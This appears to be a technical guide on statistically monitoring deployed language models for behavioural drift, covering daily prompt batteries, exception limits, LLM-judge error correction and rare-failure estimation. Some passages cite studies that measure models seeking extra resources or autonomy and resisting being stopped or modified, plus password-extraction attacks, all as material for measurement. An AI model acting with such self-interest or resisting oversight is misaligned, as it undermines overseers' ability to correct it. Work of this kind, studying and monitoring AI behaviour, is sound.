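A bank already records its profit or loss each day, so a supervisor only has to define the limit. For a language model, an evaluator also has to construct the daily result, so they must choose a behaviour, a set of prompts, a judge, a period and a limit. In the running example, a judge marks the answers to the same 500 prompts every day. The validated version averages ten failures a day, and a day with 19 or more is an exception.

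### From a behaviour to a pass or fail

The behaviour has to be narrow enough for two people to agree whether an answer shows it. Kaplan, for example, tests self-interest by asking whether a model declines options that would give it more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. A model can seek the extra resource, decline it or hedge, and only declining counts as acceptable. Accepting hedging as well would lower the failure rate for the same answers, so the evaluator must settle such rules before measuring the baseline.

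A battery written in advance can miss changes that nobody expected. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) looks for these changes by comparing two versions' answers to a wide range of prompts. One AI model describes a difference between the versions. Another reads answers to new prompts, without knowing which version wrote them, and scores how well each fits the description. When the researchers secretly gave a model one of 36 personality traits, the method identified the trait in every run. The method produces descriptions rather than a daily count, so it is better suited to choosing behaviours for the next battery than to running the current one.

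Prompts that always pass or always fail use compute but add little information. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran a model ten times on 12,032 exam questions, with some randomness in its answers. It got 5,604 of them right every time or wrong every time. The researchers suggest dropping such questions when comparing a model with a compressed copy of itself. Dropping them is riskier in monitoring, because a new fault may first appear on prompts that have never failed. In their two tests, the dropped questions accounted for 11% and 14% of the verdicts that changed.

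The same judge should be used throughout, even if it is imperfect. Mistakes it makes both at validation and afterwards largely cancel in the comparison, though they can still make a change look smaller than it is. One of Kaplan's judges recognised only 77% of answers known to be harmful. With that judge, a rise from 10 real failures to 20 would appear as a rise from about 8 to 15. When failures are very rare, the judge's false positives matter more. The evaluator should also keep every answer, so that a better judge can mark the old and new ones together.

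### Why the limit is 19

If each of the 500 prompts has an independent 2% chance of failing, the probability of at least $k$ failures in a day is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{x=k}^{500} \binom{500}{x}\, 0.02^{x}\, 0.98^{500-x}.$$

The evaluator wants the lowest limit that an unchanged system reaches on fewer than 1% of days.

| Exception at | Unchanged (2%) | Failure rate 3% | Failure rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
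| 18 or more | 1.34% of days | 25% | 71% |
| 19 or more | 0.66% | 18% | 62% |
| 20 or more | 0.31% | 12% | 53% |

No limit gives an exception rate of exactly 1%, because failures come in whole numbers. Exactly 18 failures occur on 0.68% of days, and the evaluator has to count either all of those days or none of them. Tossing a coin on each one would bring the rate to almost exactly 1%, but few providers would accept an alarm that depended on a coin toss. It is simpler to keep the limit at 19 and use its true rate of 0.66% in later calculations. The possible rates are further apart in a smaller battery. With 100 prompts, an unchanged system has six or more failures on 1.5% of days and seven or more on 0.4%. Banks hardly have this problem, since profit and loss can take almost any value.

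A single run with this limit detects only large changes. The failure rate would have to reach about 4.5% for the run to have an 80% chance of producing an exception.

### Bad responses or bad days

The evaluator could instead count every bad response as an exception and expect ten a day. This keeps the information lost when each day's results are reduced to yes or no, so a total over 20 runs detects a lasting rise to 3% much better than a count of bad days does. But the calculation treats those 10,000 responses as independent, which they are not if something affects all of a day's answers together.

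Suppose server conditions make the failure rate 1.5% on some days and 2.5% on others, with equal probability. The average is still 2%, but one day in 40 now has at least 19 failures, which is almost four times as often as planned. The total over 20 runs would reach the earlier alarm level of 250 failures about ten times as often as planned.

A model's scores can shift even when the model itself has not changed. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. Its scores showed no long-term trend, but about 20% of their variation followed daily and weekly cycles, which moved the average by up to 14 points on a 100-point scale. Heavy server use is a possible cause, but the study did not test it. The study also used only one physics problem,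 so the size of the effect may differ on other tasks. An evaluator can remove the daily cycle by running the battery at the same hour each day, but the baseline then describes only that hour.

It is best to define exceptions by day and keep the verdict on each response. The day is a natural unit for faults that affect many responses, and the verdicts let the evaluator count failures or trace them to particular prompts. A single response should count as an exception only when the behaviour is so serious, and was so rare at validation, that one instance calls for action.

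### How much an unchanged system varies

Shared faults make daily counts vary more than the binomial distribution implies, but a fixed battery of prompts can make them vary less. Suppose that 20 of the 500 prompts each fail half the time and the other 480 never fail. The average is again ten failures a day, but the count can't exceed 20 and its standard deviation is 2.2 instead of 3.1. An unchanged system would reach 19 failures on only about one day in 50,000, and the right limit would be 16. If an update made five of those 480 prompts fail every time, the failure rate would rise to 3%. A limit of 16 would detect this change on 41% of days, compared with 6% for a limit of 19.

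Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a score into two parts that explain this effect:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(A)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathrm{E}[A \mid x]\big)}_{\text{differences between questions}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x\big(\mathrm{Var}[A \mid x]\big)}_{\text{randomness in answers}}.$$

Here $A$ is the score on a question $x$. The binomial calculation includes both parts, but only the second causes variation when the questions stay the same. The first matters when the evaluator draws conclusions about questions outside the battery.

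Repeating a test is an easy way to measure the randomness in a model's answers. Kübler and colleagues reran a model on 25,282 questions at zero temperature, then changed only the software or hardware that served it. Two other studies repeated tests of refusal, in which a judge decides whether the model declined a request. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) compared repeated runs at zero temperature, and *The Instability of Safety* (2025) used five random seeds, the numbers that start a model's random choices.

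| Repeated test | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Kübler and colleagues, same setup | 1.3% |
| Kübler and colleagues, different software or hardware | 2.4 to 2.8% |
| *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, zero temperature | 1.0 to 4.3% |
| *The Instability of Safety*, any of five seeds, zero temperature | 5 to 12% of prompts |
| *The Instability of Safety*, any of five seeds, temperature 1 | 12 to 24% of prompts |

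The last two figures are higher partly because a verdict has more chances to change over five runs than over two. The judge also contributed, and for one model it alone caused at least 9 of the 81 changes at zero temperature.

Most of these changes cancel out. In Kübler and colleagues' tests, the share of correct answers moved by no more than 0.14 percentage points. The wording of answers varies far more than the verdicts. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeated prompts 20 or 30 times at zero temperature. For GPT-4o mini, the number of different answers averaged 24% of the number of runs, and slightly rewording the prompts raised this to 57%. A battery should therefore use exactly the same prompts each time, and an exception should depend on the verdicts rather than the wording of the answers.

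The evaluator still needs a baseline from the system itself, spread over many days, because 30 runs in one afternoon would miss any difference between days. With 30 daily runs, the evaluator can compare the variance of the failure counts with the binomial value of 9.8. If the binomial model were right, the variance would exceed 14.4 only about 5% of the time. A variance above 14.4 suggests that days differ and that the limit should be higher. A variance well below 9.8 suggests that a few prompts cause most of the failures and that the limit should be lower.

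Daily testing is already practical. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) tests models from seven companies on about 100 everyday tasks each day, and a complete run costs less than $50. Over two weeks in August 2026, scores moved enough to change the models' ranking, and the top three often swapped places. This is weak evidence of drift, because chance alone could give a standard deviation of up to 4 points for a model that gets 80% of 100 tasks right. In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to get worse within days, and OpenAI then announced changes to the model on 29 July. The timing is consistent with a real change, but the trial lasted only nine days.

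### Testing the test with known changes

An evaluator who sees no exceptions needs to know what size of change the battery would have caught. Kaplan treats a battery like a laboratory scale, checking it first against itself and then against known weights. The study used two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Thirty questions, each in six wordings, tested self-interest, and thirty more tested whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. A third set contained 35 harmful requests.

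The check of a model against itself, which Kaplan calls a null test, uses the pairs of samples from 40 configurations mentioned earlier. On self-interest, the differences largely cancelled out across configurations, averaging only 0.6 percentage points. The number of significant differences in the other two sets was also no higher than chance would produce, with one for accepting oversight and none for harmful requests.

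Kaplan trained copies of each model on 6,000 medical questions, varying only the share of subtly harmful answers, so the amount of harmful training was known. The table gives the change in acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with a copy trained only on correct advice. The Qwen figures are with reasoning switched off, which makes a large difference to the results.

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
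|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | −5 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −43 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −19 | −27 | −31 |

The measured drift grows with the dose, as expected. At the smallest dose, the fall was 5 points, which the battery cannot distinguish from chance.

Kaplan defines the smallest detectable drift as the change that a test at the 5% level would find 80% of the time. This equals 2.8 standard errors, of which 1.96 are needed to reach significance and 0.84 to do so 80% of the time. On self-interest, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points when the model gave acceptable answers 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points when its answers were more mixed. For the 35 harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points, so a test on that set would miss even quite serious changes. Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

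Most of the uncertainty came from the models. The judge gave the same verdict on 98.5% of the 600 answers it marked twice, and its inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variance in comparisons of self-interest. Kaplan concludes that more questions would improve precision more than a better judge would. That is right for random error, but this calculation would not include the mistakes of a judge that always misreads the same kind of answer.

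Readings of the same unmodified model also differed by up to about 3 points between server instances, as much as the smallest drift the battery could detect. One 2.8-point difference almost vanished when Kaplan excluded answers that took no clear position, so the judge's handling of unclear answers may explain part of it. An evaluator should include several servers in the baseline or compare versions on the same server.

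These results come from two small models that Kaplan changed on purpose. A provider's update might change behaviour without producing such an orderly pattern. Because the doses were known, the results do show that the battery responds to one kind of real change, which a record without exceptions could not show.

### A limit for each behaviour

Kaplan began with a broader set of tests covering seven behaviours. After fully harmful training, the overall rate of acceptable answers fell by only 2.6 points, and the 95% interval ran from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4. But self-interest had worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline. The largest of several measured changes is likely to be an overestimate, so Kaplan wrote new questions for these two behaviours and measured again. On the new questions, self-interest had worsened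 by 12 points, which was still a clear change.

The running example has the same weakness if its 500 prompts cover five behaviours with 100 prompts each. Suppose a fault raises the failure rate for one behaviour from 2% to 10%. The total number of failures reaches 19 on only 44% of days. If the evaluator also counts eight or more failures in any one behaviour as an exception, that limit alone catches the fault on 79% of days. The new limit adds false alarms on fewer than 0.5% of days.

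Separate limits do worse than a limit on the total when a change is spread evenly. If the failure rate rises to 3% for all five behaviours, at least one behaviour reaches its limit of eight failures on only 5% of days, while the total reaches its limit of 19 on 18% of days. Kübler and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations, where pooling all tasks worked best for a general decline and testing the largest drop worked best when a single task was affected. An evaluator can use both limits here and still have false alarms on only about 1% of days.

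### Rewordings are not new evidence

Writing six versions of a question is cheaper than writing six questions, but the answers tend to pass or fail together. If each question has $m$ wordings and their results have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With six wordings of each question and a correlation of 0.4 between their answers, the factor is 3, so 180 answers carry only as much information as 60 independent ones. The factor was as high as 3 in Kaplan's comparisons.

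Counting related prompts as separate exceptions can mislead. Suppose five prompts begin to fail after an update and none stop failing, and that any change was as likely to be good as bad. If the prompts are unrelated, the chance that all five changes would be bad is 1 in 32. But if they are five wordings of one question, there has been only one change, and the chance that it would be bad is 1 in 2.

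The usual remedy is to resample whole questions. A program draws questions at random from the battery, with replacement, until it has as many as the battery contains. Each drawn question keeps all its wordings and repeated answers, from both the old and new versions. The program calculates the difference in failure rates between the versions, then repeats the process, 10,000 times in Kaplan's study. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples this way because treating repeated answers as independent understates the error.

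A formula by Evan Miller, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) restates, gives a similar correction without resampling:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{2}{n^2} \sum_{\text{groups } g}\; \sum_{\text{pairs } a<b \text{ in } g} d_a\, d_b.$$

Here $SE$ is the ordinary standard error, $n$ is the number of answers, and $d_a$ is the score of answer $a$ minus the average of all scores. Each group contains related answers, such as answers to different wordings of one question, and the sum counts each pair within a group once. The added term is positive when answers in the same group tend to score above or below the average together.

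The evaluator needs this correction when inferring "the system behaves worse" from "these 500 prompts fail more often", because the broader claim depends on how many different questions support it. Setting the daily limit does not require it, because the battery contains the same wordings every day and the baseline runs already reflect them.

### Comparing the same prompts

When both versions are available, the evaluator can compare their results prompt by prompt. Suppose the validated version fails 10 prompts and the new one fails 20. The new version fails 14 prompts that the validated one passed, and passes four that it failed. If the versions were equally good, each of these 18 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 14 or more being new failures would be 1.5%. This calculation is an exact, one-sided form of McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend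 for finding models that have become worse. It ignores every prompt on which the versions agree.

Pairing two models' results question by question can make small differences much easier to detect. Kübler and colleagues tested a copy of Llama that stored some of its intermediate results at lower precision, and its accuracy was 0.79 percentage points lower than the original's. This loss was about 4.2 standard errors when they paired the results, but would have been only about 1.8 if they had treated the two scores as independent. Wang considers a test of 164 programming problems on which models score about 50%. Two models' scores must differ by 11 points to be significant without pairing and by 8 with it. Also averaging several answers to each problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

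Wang recommends averaging repeated answers, whereas Kaplan recommends adding questions. Both reduce the effect of randomness in the answers, but adding questions also reduces the uncertainty from the choice of questions. New questions are therefore better if they are no harder to obtain than repeated answers, but repetition is useful when good questions are scarce.

Running both versions on the same servers at the same time also cancels out the effect of any fault or daily cycle that affects them equally. A provider can do this for as long as it keeps the validated version. An outside evaluator often has only stored answers from that version, so differences between days still affect the comparison.

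McNemar's test detects only a net loss or gain. Another compressed copy of Llama was no less accurate than the original but changed the verdict on 8.7% of questions. Unchanged copies had differed on only 1.3 to 2.8%, so the compressed copy's behaviour had changed. Kübler and colleagues treat such a copy as harmless, which is reasonable if only accuracy matters. An evaluator who cares about individual answers should set a separate limit on the number of changed verdicts.

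### Any change, or only one that matters?

With enough prompts, a test will detect changes too small for anyone to care about. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing a tolerance. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, build one into their test. Instead of asking whether two versions behave identically, it asks whether the distance between their distributions of scores exceeds a tolerance $\epsilon$:

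$$H_0: \mathcal{D}(P_{\text{old}}, P_{\text{new}}) \le \epsilon \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: \mathcal{D}(P_{\text{old}}, P_{\text{new}}) > \epsilon.$$

The distance is the largest average difference that a small neural network can find between the two sets of scores. That number is hard to interpret by itself, so Richter and colleagues based the tolerance on the distances produced by changes they considered acceptable. In a test of toxic language, they used 0.0038, the distance between a model and the same model with different sampling settings. In a test of translation, they used the distance produced by adding worked examples to the prompt.

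At the strict tolerance for toxicity, the test flagged all five versions trained on unrelated tasks. At higher tolerances, it stopped flagging the versions closest to the original. One version, trained on harmless-sounding tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, had moved further towards toxic language than a model deliberately trained to refuse less. This is a good reason to set the tolerance by an update's effect on behaviour and not by how harmless the update sounds.

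In the running example, an evaluator might decide that any failure rate up to 3% is acceptable. The limit should then be calculated for a system that fails 3% of the time. Such a system would have 25 or more failures on 1.006% of days, slightly above the 1% allowed, so the limit becomes 26. A system still at 2% would almost never reach this limit, but a system that had risen to 4% would reach it on only 11% of days, compared with 62% for the old limit. More data can make the rise easier to detect. Over 20 runs, an alarm set at 345 total failures would catch a rise to 4% more than 99% of the time, and a system at exactly 3% would trigger it less than 1% of the time.

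A tolerance also makes a test useful when it raises no alarm. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) compares two groups of answers by their similarity in meaning, and shuffles answers between the groups to see how large a difference chance would produce. The paper stresses that a negative result means only that the test found no difference on its chosen measure of similarity.

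Kaplan also reports how large a drift could remain undetected, measured as the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. For Qwen after training with 25% harmful answers, the range was 9.2 points in either direction, so an evaluator with a tolerance of 5 points could not have concluded that the drift was within tolerance. When the harmful examples were in the prompt instead of the training data, the range was 2.5 points, and the same evaluator could have concluded that any drift was within tolerance.

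The evaluator has to base the tolerance on the consequences of failure, because a statistical test can't determine how much failure is acceptable. A rise in the failure rate from 2% to 3% might be trivial for awkward phrasing but unacceptable for wrong drug doses. The evaluator should set the tolerance before seeing the results, since a provider that chose it afterwards could make almost any change look acceptable.

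## Why do rare failures and rare drift produce misleading alarms?

With a daily battery of 500 prompts, a failure rate of 2% gives an evaluator about ten failures a day to count. For wrong drug doses, the tolerable rate might be one answer in 100,000, which would produce about one failure every 200 days. Long runs of clean results then give little reassurance, and most of the failures a judge flags may be grading errors. Similarly, when few systems have changed, most drift alarms may be false.

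### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system gives $n$ acceptable answers in a row. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, an evaluator who sees no failures in $n$ trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. One clean run of 500 prompts therefore shows only that the rate is probably below 0.6%. To show that it is below one in 100,000, the evaluator needs 300,000 clean answers, or 600 daily runs of the 500-prompt battery.

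Even a much safer system could fail this test. With a true failure rate of one in a million, it would still have a 26% chance of at least one failure in 300,000 answers. Detecting a change in the failure rate takes even more data. A test with a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power needs about 1.2 million answers to detect a rise from one to two failures in 100,000.

These answers should also come from many different prompts. Running a fixed battery of 500 questions 600 times would not be enough, because all 300,000 answers would be to the same 500 questions.

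Large providers have enough traffic to detect rarer failures, but they reach a limit too. Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would appear in ChatGPT at a rate above about 0.003%, the lowest rate they expected to detect. By the rule of three, 100,000 conversations without a failure give the same bound. They add that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once would be about 10%.

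### Estimating failures from near misses

An ordinary test records whether an answer failed, but not how close the system came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each prompt would produce a particular bad answer, which can be above zero even if every sampled answer is acceptable. They converted each probability $p$ into a score,

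$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and took the ten prompts with the highest scores. On a graph of the score against the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed it, these points often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. On the fitted line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces $-\ln p$ by a third. The worst of 100,000 prompts should then produce a bad answer about one time in 60.

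In their main test, Jones and colleagues chose prompts that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little computation. A smaller test sampled whole answers and searched them for keywords, and its average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

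The method assumes that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution, and that the highest test scores are typical of the more extreme scores not seen in testing. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

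One cause of such errors is that some kinds of prompt are too rare to appear in the test. In another of their experiments, users tried to extract a secret password, and 0.32% of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Extending a line through the 44 scores could not show how well the missing attacks would work.

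Schwarzer and Niekum address the problem by training the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main settings. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this method, and the retrained model needs a new baseline.

An evaluator with access to the weights can also make failures more common on purpose. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activations to create an unsafe copy, sampled answers from the copy, and corrected for the difference:

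$$\hat r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $p(x_i)$ and $q(x_i)$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy would write answer $x_i$, and $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. If the original is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. With 500 samples, the method could estimate rates of around one in 10,000, and it generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

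However, each estimate applies to only one prompt, and small changes in wording can change it greatly. The estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was five in a trillion for one request, but 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings of it.

For events rarer still, the estimate can depend on the method. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated the probability that a given word or word fragment would become a very small model's first choice, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for triggering prompts often found none and returned zero. An existing method that recombined the model's internal activations avoided the zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's method breaks the rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as nine steps with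 a 10% chance each make one in a billion. It was less biased in two of the three models and about equally biased in the third.

These methods are better suited to finding dangerous prompts than to detecting modest drift. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten can't reveal a doubling of the failure rate unless the error stays the same, and a method that returns zero both before and after an update will miss the change. Jones and colleagues suggest a more promising use, tracking the highest failure probability during deployment. A rise in near misses could warn the evaluator before any failure occurs, although the evaluator would need access to the model's output probabilities or the budget to sample each prompt many times.

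### When most reported failures are false

Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good answers. Among 100,000 answers, the judge flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 good answers. About 92% of its flags are therefore false, and the apparent failure rate is 1.089%, almost eleven times the true one.

If the true rate doubles, the apparent rate rises to only 1.178%. The table shows how many answers an evaluator needs to detect the doubling with a one-sided test that has a 5% false alarm rate and 90% power, assuming the baseline flag rate is known exactly.

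| Judge | Share of flags that are false | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 12,000 |
| Catches 90% of failures, wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers | 53% | 24,000 |
| Catches all failures, wrongly flags 1% | 91% | 99,000 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 92% | 120,000 |

Wrong flags increase the required sample more than missed failures do, because good answers far outnumber failures. Reducing the share of good answers wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% shrinks the required sample by 80%, while catching the remaining 10% of failures shrinks it by less than a fifth. The problem is much milder at the running example's 2% failure rate, where only about 35% of the same judge's flags would be wrong.

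Judge errors can also distort tests that sample the same prompt many times. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, and to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would produce at least one flag for 63% of requests. But the judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B. If its errors were spread evenly, it must have wrongly flagged fewer than about one in 50,000 of that model's answers. The high figure for Llama is therefore probably not just judge error, unless the judge wrongly flagged Llama's answers much more often.

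### Correcting for the judge

If the judge's error rates are known, an evaluator can work backwards from the flags to the true rate. Let $p$ be the share of answers flagged, $q_1$ the probability that the judge flags a real failure, and $q_0$ the probability that it passes a good answer. The true failure rate is then

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

In the example, this gives the correct rate, (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.001. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how the formula's estimates vary in large samples when the judge is an AI model.

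In practice, people have to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ by labelling a sample of answers themselves. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}.$$

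Here $n$ is the number of answers that only the judge has marked, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of good and bad answers that people have labelled. When failures are rare, $\theta^2$ is tiny and the last term contributes little, so almost all the labelling should go to good answers. Lee and colleagues first label a small pilot sample and use it to decide how to divide the remaining labelling between good and bad answers.

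The correction works poorly for very rare failures. With 100,000 judged answers and 1,000 labelled good ones, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points, more than three times the true failure rate. If the evaluator measured the wrong-flag rate as 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.21%, which looks like a doubling, and at 1.1% it would be negative. The formula also becomes unstable when the judge is little better than guessing, because the denominator approaches zero.

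To decide whether to raise an alarm, an evaluator can adjust the limit instead of the measured failure rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set to estimate the judge's error rates, then compares the judge's failure count with a limit that allows for those errors. For the judge in the example, a tolerated failure rate of 0.2% becomes a limit of 1.178% of answers flagged, before any allowance for uncertainty. This method avoids impossible estimates, but it needs information about the judge as good as correcting the rate would need.

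### Do the judge's errors cancel?

Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge is good enough for detecting drift, because constant biases cancel in the comparison unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. The algebra largely supports this. With constant error rates,

$$p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}} = (q_0 + q_1 - 1)(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{old}}),$$

so the wrong flags drop out on average. In the example, a true rise of 0.1 percentage points appears as a rise of 0.089 points.

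However, the wrong flags also add random variation, which doesn't cancel. The figure of 120,000 answers is already based on a judge with constant error rates. A fixed battery may need fewer answers, because a judge that misjudges the same ones every time adds less variation between runs.

The judge's error rates may also change when the model does, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose an update makes answers longer, and the judge now wrongly flags 1.1% of good answers instead of 1%. The share flagged would rise to 1.189%, slightly higher than if the true failure rate had doubled instead.

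Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this when comparing two models on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction, with one set of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. The judge was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers and considerably better on Qwen's. A second judge led to the same wrong conclusion. Another method, which used separate human labels for each model, got the direction right but overestimated the gap at about 14 points.

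Two versions of one model are probably more alike than models from different companies, so an evaluator should usually see smaller errors than these. Kaplan's argument is convincing for the large shifts in that study, where a net of up to 43% of answers changed from acceptable to unacceptable. It is much weaker for a failure rate of 0.1%, because a change of 0.1 percentage points in the judge's wrong-flag rate can make the failure rate appear to double. Before trusting a small rise, the evaluator should have people label answers from both versions and check whether the judge's error rates changed.

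### People who check the flags

A person who checks the judge's flags can remove most of the false ones, but people often miss things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts, too, miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the regular workload of a breast-screening service, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, they missed 12%.

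Reading chatbot answers is a different task, and about 8% of the flags in the example are real, so a reviewer of flags might do better than this. But even a reviewer who missed 30% of the real failures among the flags would be useful. Together, the judge and the reviewer would catch 63% of failures. If the reviewer also dismissed every false flag, detecting a doubling of the failure rate would take about 19,000 answers instead of 120,000. With the baseline system, only about 200 of those 19,000 answers would be flagged for the reviewer to read.

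The reviewer's miss rate may not stay constant, though. If reviewers notice a larger share of failures when failures are common, the number they confirm will rise faster than the true number. An evaluator can reduce this problem by mixing known failures into the queue, which keeps failures from becoming too rare and lets the evaluator measure how many the reviewer misses.

### When few systems have drifted

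An alarm can mislead even if every verdict is correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 banks' risk models have slipped from 99% to 97% coverage. At the error rates behind the Basle Committee's zones, about 44 of those 50 will have five or more exceptions in a year and land in the amber zone or worse. About 102 of the 950 accurate models will land there too, so only about 30% of the alarms will be right.

The share of alarms that are right is called the predictive value. If a proportion $\pi$ of systems have drifted, and the test has power $W$ and false alarm rate $\alpha$, it equals

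$$\frac{\pi W}{\pi W + (1-\pi)\alpha}.$$

| Models that have slipped to 97% coverage | Amber or worse: alarms that are right | Red: alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 90% |
| 5% | 30% | 98% |
| 20% | 67% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 89% | 99.9% |

A red result is convincing at every base rate in the table, but only 11 of 50 slipped models would get one, so the test would miss 78% of them. A green result is quite informative when drift is rare, since fewer than 1% of the green models in the example have slipped.

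Nobody knows the base rate of drift in deployed language models, but it is probably higher just after a release than in a quiet week. In the running example, the chance of an exception is 0.66% if the system is unchanged and 62% if the failure rate has doubled. If the rate has doubled on one day in 100, about half of exceptions reflect a real doubling. If one release in five doubles the rate, about 96% of exceptions on the day after a release do. An evaluator should therefore worry more about the same 19 failures when the provider has just changed something.

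### Hundreds of behaviours at once

Monitoring many behaviours makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an evaluator tests 200 behaviours, each with its own 500 prompts, a normal failure rate of 2% and a limit of 19 failures. If nothing has changed, there is a 74% chance of at least one exception on any given day.

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false alarm among all the tests. The Bonferroni correction is a simple way to keep it below 5%: divide the 5% by the number of tests. This gives each behaviour a false alarm rate of 0.025%, which raises the limit from 19 to 23 and cuts the chance of detecting a doubling from 62% to 28%. The evaluator would need about 900 prompts per behaviour, instead of 500, to restore most of the lost power.

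A less strict aim is to control the false discovery rate, the average share of alarms that are false. In the usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the evaluator first calculates, for each behaviour, the probability that an unchanged system would produce a result at least as bad. The evaluator then ranks these probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th probability is at most $0.05 \times k/200$, and raises an alarm for the first $k$ behaviours.

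Suppose the failure rate has doubled for ten of the 200 behaviours.

| Rule | Typical limit | False alarms expected | Real changes found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 19 | 1.3 | 6.2 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | About 22 | 0.1 | About 3.5 |
| Family-wise error rate of 5% | 23 | 0.05 | 2.8 |

Controlling the false discovery rate gains little here because few behaviours have changed. If 50 had changed, the limit would typically fall back to 19 and the test would find about 62% of them. Controlling the false discovery rate therefore suits a major update, which may affect many behaviours at once.

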